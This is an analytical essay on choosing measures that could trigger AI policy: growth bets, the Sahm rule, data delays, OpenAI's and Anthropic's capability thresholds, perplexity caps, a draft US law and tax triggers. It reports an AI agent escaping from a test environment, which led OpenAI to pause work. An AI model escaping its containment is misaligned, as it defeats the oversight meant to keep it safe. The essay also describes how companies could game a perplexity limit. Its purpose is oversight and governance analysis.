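The odds are an imperfect estimate of probability, though. If the economy grows explosively, everyone will be richer and $240,000 will matter less, so MacAskill's side has reason to demand better odds than its beliefs alone would justify. An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, reproduced in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, partly solves this problem by setting the stakes in shares of a stock-market fund, which would probably gain value in a boom. Barnett wins if either world output or the world's use of primary energy exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043. Using two measures protects him if a faulty price index hides a boom, but a question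 that includes energy use must also specify whose statistics to use, because organisations treat wind and solar power differently.

The period over which growth is measured can also change the result. Suppose output is flat for a year and then grows steadily by 20% between one January and the next. Average output over the second year is only about 10% higher than over the first. A rule based on calendar-year averages and a 15% threshold would miss the boom unless it lasted into another year. A rule based on one quarter's annualised growth would detect the boom much sooner, but a single unusual quarter could trigger the rule.

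Questions also have to specify which data release will settle them. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) shows that statisticians raised their estimate of American GDP for the third quarter of 2026 between the first and second releases. Forecasts made in November therefore started from a lower level than those made in December, and comparing them without an adjustment would overstate how optimistic forecasters had become. Using the first published figure settles a question quickly, but later revisions should be more accurate.

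No official release solves the problem of outdated price indexes and free products. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* avoids it by using real world output measured "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky can win if Caplan finds it plausible that output has reached four times a reference level. This works between two people who trust each other but would not work for a public forecasting site. Panels of experts are the usual substitute, but people may confuse what they expect to happen with what they expect a panel to decide. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute had to revise a report after an error of this kind.

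None of these bets requires proof that AI caused the growth. That hardly matters for thresholds of 15% or 30% a year, since nothing else seems likely to produce such growth within a couple of decades, but it matters a great deal for a threshold of 4%, because American growth averaged 4% from 1951 to 1973 without AI. AI can also affect GDP without causing a transformation. For example, macroeconomists whose answers were reported by Econbrowser think a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause of the next recession.

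One question that would meet these requirements is whether annual US real GDP per person will exceed its highest earlier annual figure by 15% in any calendar year up to 2035. The answer would be based on the annual figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's second estimate for each fourth quarter, without later revisions, and growth from any cause would count. Forecasters could answer twice, once with no assumption about AI and once assuming that AI has surpassed people at most tasks by 2030.

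## Which measure should set off a policy?

If American GDP per person began growing much faster in January 2030, the annual figure for that year would appear in February or March 2031. That delay is acceptable for settling a forecast, but a government that had promised to act on the figure would start more than a year late.

A policy trigger needs data that arrives quickly. The data should come from a source that can be held to account, because whoever stands to lose from the policy will dispute the figure. Someone also has to decide how many errors are tolerable. Any trigger will sometimes fire when it shouldn't and sometimes fail to fire when it should, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

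### The Sahm rule

Economists already have a good example of such a trigger. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, proposed that the US government automatically send people money at the start of a recession. Payments would begin once the three-month average of the unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its lowest point in the previous year.

In the three months to February 2008, American unemployment averaged 4.97%, which was 0.53 points above its lowest three-month average of the previous year, 4.43%. That would have triggered the rule when the February figure came out in March. These are today's revised figures. The first estimates were slightly lower and would have delayed the signal by a month or two. The committee of economists that officially dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier.

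The unemployment rate is a suitable trigger for a policy because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every month, revises it little, and has no stake in whether the policy pays out. The rate is also directly relevant to who needs help.

The rule can still be wrong. In July 2024 the gap again reached 0.53 points, and no recession followed. Sahm doubted the signal at the time, partly because immigration had enlarged the workforce and so raised unemployment without the usual layoffs. Her proposed first round of payments, 0.7% of GDP, would have been about $200 billion.

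Whether that is an acceptable mistake depends on what a miss would cost. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, it makes sense to act once the probability of a real emergency exceeds

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If missing a recession does nine times as much harm as a needless round of payments, the government should pay out at any probability above 10%. A catastrophe from AI would be far worse than a recession, which is a reason to make the trigger very sensitive. But halting AI development needlessly could also do great harm, by delaying medicines or letting less careful rivals gain ground.

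Sahm could choose a threshold of half a percentage point by looking back at about a dozen post-war recessions. AI has no comparable record, so anyone who sets a threshold for a transition has to guess how often it will give a false alarm and how often it will miss a real transition.

### The price of waiting

Some data arrive much sooner than others:

| Data | How often | When they appear | Who holds them |
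|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | Monthly | About a week after the month ends | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US GDP | Quarterly | About a month after the quarter ends, with revisions for years | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| US TFP | Yearly | Nearly three months after the year ends | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Electricity | Continuously | Within hours for a whole grid, but often a year or more for data centres as a group | Grid operators and utilities |
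| Research speed-up inside AI companies | Continuously, in principle | When the company chooses | AI companies |

Suppose a trigger required two quarters of unusually fast GDP growth and used the second estimate, which comes out two months after the quarter ends. The trigger would be met eight months after the growth began. If officials then took a month to act, the total delay would be nine months. If the relevant AI capability doubled every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon for software tasks, it would grow by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, during the delay, so rules designed for the AI that caused the growth would apply to much more capable systems.

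| Delay | Growth in capability |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 9 months | 4.8 times |
| 14 months | 11 times |
| 18 months | 23 times |

A change in January takes about fourteen months to appear in the yearly TFP figures, counting only the delay in publishing. Firms also need time to adopt a new system before output responds, so the full delay between a new capability and its effect on GDP is probably much longer.

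Measures closer to the technology can also take a while to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dates the acceleration to April 2024, using data that includes a model released in November 2025. A change of trend is easy to date afterwards, but in the summer of 2024 an observer would have had only a few data points from after the change.

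Electricity has a different weakness. Coyle and Poquiz point out that the data centres behind one AI service may be in several countries. A national trigger might therefore respond to where companies build data centres, even if most of AI's effects occurred elsewhere.

### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies' own safety frameworks come closest to working triggers for AI safety. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would be too dangerous without enough safeguards, such as helping someone with basic training make a biological weapon. They then link test results to decisions about development and release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both include AI that speeds up AI research.

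The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their work in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI would stop further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

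As of spring 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best model, counting better methods as well as more chips, had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress in one would therefore mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

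Doubling the pace of AI research is a much lower threshold than quintupling it. By Greenblatt's formula, with computing power held fixed, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace and about 19 times as productive to quintuple it.

OpenAI describes the speed clause as a lagging indicator, and the lag is a serious problem. If progress ran at five times the 2024 pace for three months before anyone declared the threshold crossed, the field would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The clause about a superhuman researcher could trigger a policy sooner, but people would have to agree on what counts as one.

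Anthropic has tried to measure the pace directly. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's notes on its safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company combines scores from many benchmarks into one number using item response theory, a method from exam design. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model's expected score depends on the gap between them. Testers can then compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

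This gets around a common problem with fixed thresholds. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and a trigger set at 95% would never have fired.

The index still leaves open how long a burst of progress has to last. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that with Mythos Preview, Anthropic made about as much progress in two months as would normally take half a year. Suppose progress before and after was normal:

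| Period measured | Progress made, in months of normal progress | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 | 3 times |
| 6 months | 10 | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 16 | 1.3 times |

The burst is well above Anthropic's threshold when measured over two months, but far below it when measured over a year. Progress would have to run at triple speed for six months to average twice the normal speed over a year. Anthropic can act earlier by projecting the trend forward, but this relies on its own judgement. It also needs separate evidence that AI caused the acceleration, since more chips or more staff could raise the index too.

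### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Both companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds, and crossing one would be expensive. Anthropic has let outsiders check, giving METR unusual access to its internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

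That worry is reasonable, but it also means that readers have to take METR's word, and METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An arrangement like this works only if both sides of a dispute trust the same evaluator.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish three things regularly: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk staff have. These figures would be a much better basis for a trigger than GDP. But a company that publishes them voluntarily can stop, and it would be most tempted to stop when they began to look alarming.

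### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that developers could calculate before a model was finished. When a language model reads a text, it gives every possible next fragment a probability. If *p* is the probability that it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = *e*^loss.

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

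In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that developers agree on perplexity limits that no one would go below until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some definite milestone. He thinks AI's abilities come mostly from training ever better predictors of text, and that other methods mainly put this intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's own figures, though they help its competitors.

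Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They also argue that the rules must be shared, because a careful company that stops alone falls behind. OpenAI says it hurt its competitive position in September, when it paused work on its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

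Perplexity's great advantage as a trigger is that it is available early. Developers can measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be. They could then stop before a dangerous system existed. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

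Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to write code and solve science problems. According to Lorica, Anthropic also objected that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

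Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning has strong evidence behind it. The Chinese writer 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures from his article, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

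A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI's own chart has the same problem on a larger scale. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the chart shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Pretraining has clearly become important again since then, so a limit would restrain more today than in 2024.

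Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into fragments differently and train on different data. This seems fixable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of texts.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried about companies gaming the limit. It forbids models that predict too well, so a company would gain by making its model look worse. They imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every fragment containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity is infinite even if it is very good at everything else. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler cases might not even count as cheating. For example, a company might have good technical reasons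 to train its models to predict several fragments at a time.

Better training methods would also accumulate unused under a cap. If the cap were lifted, or a company broke it or had its methods stolen, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party acts as judge, because even a temporary slowdown gives people more time and companies could amend a flawed standard. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose growth threshold made output the usual yardstick for transformative AI, also called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit.

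Kaplan's objections seem decisive against using perplexity as the only limit, but much weaker against using it as one of several, since a policy that caps pretraining can also limit reinforcement learning.

### A legal limit on growth

Companies can abandon a voluntary limit, but a draft US law, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government impose one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. The center could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let the government forbid fully automated AI research.

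Most of the company thresholds set how capable a model may become before some action is required. This power concerns how *fast* capability grows. Suppose a regulator allowed one doubling a year, where companies would otherwise manage three. After three years, capability would have grown 8-fold instead of 512-fold. It would still reach 512-fold after nine years, so the limit would give six more years to prepare but wouldn't stop the growth permanently.

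A regulator would first have to choose what to count. Inputs such as chips and electricity are easier to verify than capabilities. But training methods improve so quickly that, by Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, a company with a fixed stock of chips could get about three times as much out of them each year. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem, but the regulator would then face the earlier arguments about benchmarks, indexes and perplexity.

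Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Unlike a trigger, this power leaves the decision to an official. An official can respond to surprises better than a fixed rule can, but can also put off an unpopular decision, which a rule set in advance should prevent. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants in a law.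 They too include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

Anthropic has also drafted a trigger based on harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds are clear and measure harms people care about. But before release the harm can only be predicted, so two experts could easily disagree about whether a model would meet them, and after release it may be too late to prevent the harm.

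### Jobs, wages and taxes

Income support needs quite different data. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output soars while many cognitive workers lose their jobs. An employment trigger would detect those job losses, which a GDP trigger would miss. Most measures of AI's effects face the serious difficulty of establishing that AI was the cause, but that hardly matters for income support, since people who lose their jobs need money whatever the cause.

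The United States already has such a trigger for unemployment insurance. Under the Extended Benefits programme, a state pays benefits for up to 13 extra weeks when at least 5% of insured workers are claiming unemployment benefits *and* that rate is at least 120% of its average in the same season of the previous two years. After the 2008 recession, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as a rise. In late 2010 Congress let states compare the rate with a third year back, so that benefits wouldn't end while people still couldn't find work.

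The Sahm rule can similarly miss a slow rise in unemployment. If AI raised unemployment by a steady 0.4 points a year, it would be four points higher after ten years without ever making the half-point rise that triggers the rule. A trigger for displacement by AI should therefore include a fixed level as well as a rise. It should also use the share of working-age adults who have a job, because people who give up looking for one are not counted as unemployed.

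Labour's share of income is probably the best measure for setting off a change in tax policy. A 25% tax on wages raises 15% of national income when workers receive 60% of it, but only 7.5% when they receive 30%. In a model by Pascual Restrepo, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise, labour's share approaches zero as AI advances, even though people still do some work. Taxes on wages could fund very little in such an economy.

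In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood find that if AI displaces workers, taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue, since people still spend money even when little of it comes from wages. If AI systems later absorb much of the economy's output, human consumption would also become too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems. These stages suggest two indicators, labour's share of income and the share of output that people consume. However, Agrawal and colleagues warn that traditional tax bases may become impossible to measure.

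Labour's share of income is an awkward trigger even now. It fell by several percentage points in the United States in the 2000s, long before modern AI. Statisticians have to guess how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work and how much is profit, and business owners can relabel one as the other if the tax rates differ. Since the share moves slowly, a government could use a long average and accept a delay of a year or two, which is about how long new taxes take to legislate.

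Some proposals use economic output as the trigger. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of it, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion would owe 1% of $900 billion and 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion. Output is a sensible measure for this purpose because it reflects how much there is to share. Companies could still postpone paying by reinvesting their profits or moving them between subsidiaries.

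### One indicator or several

Coyle and Poquiz conclude that no single lens will show the whole of AI's transformation of the economy. For a trigger, there is also a statistical reason to use several indicators. Suppose three of them each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a normal year and a 30% chance of missing a real emergency, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | False alarm in a normal year | Chance of a miss |
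|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 10% | 30% |
| Any of the three | 27% | 3% |
| Two of the three | 3% | 22% |
| All three | 0.1% | 66% |

Requiring two of the three indicators produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than relying on a single indicator. Accepting any one of the three makes misses rare but causes a false alarm about every four years, which would be tolerable for a policy that costs little and is easy to reverse.

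The errors would be correlated. Two benchmark indexes that rely on the same tests will be wrong together, and a company that games one will probably have gamed the other. It is better to combine indicators from different sources, such as a capability index, a common perplexity test and an outside evaluator's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research. A company can make its model look worse at predicting text, but it would then have to explain why its research was going so well. Lorica would add a measure of how well people can monitor AI systems, which none of these three indicators covers.

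Different combinations of the three early indicators could set off different actions. Any one might be enough to send in more inspectors and require weekly reports, while a halt to training could take two. GDP and TFP could still be useful years later for checking whether the early indicators were accurate and adjusting the thresholds.

A policy with a trigger also needs a rule for when it ends. Pachocki's limits would end once people could monitor AI well enough, but nobody has yet said how to measure that. Without a clear standard, companies would press to end the limits at the first good result, and an anxious regulator could keep them indefinitely.
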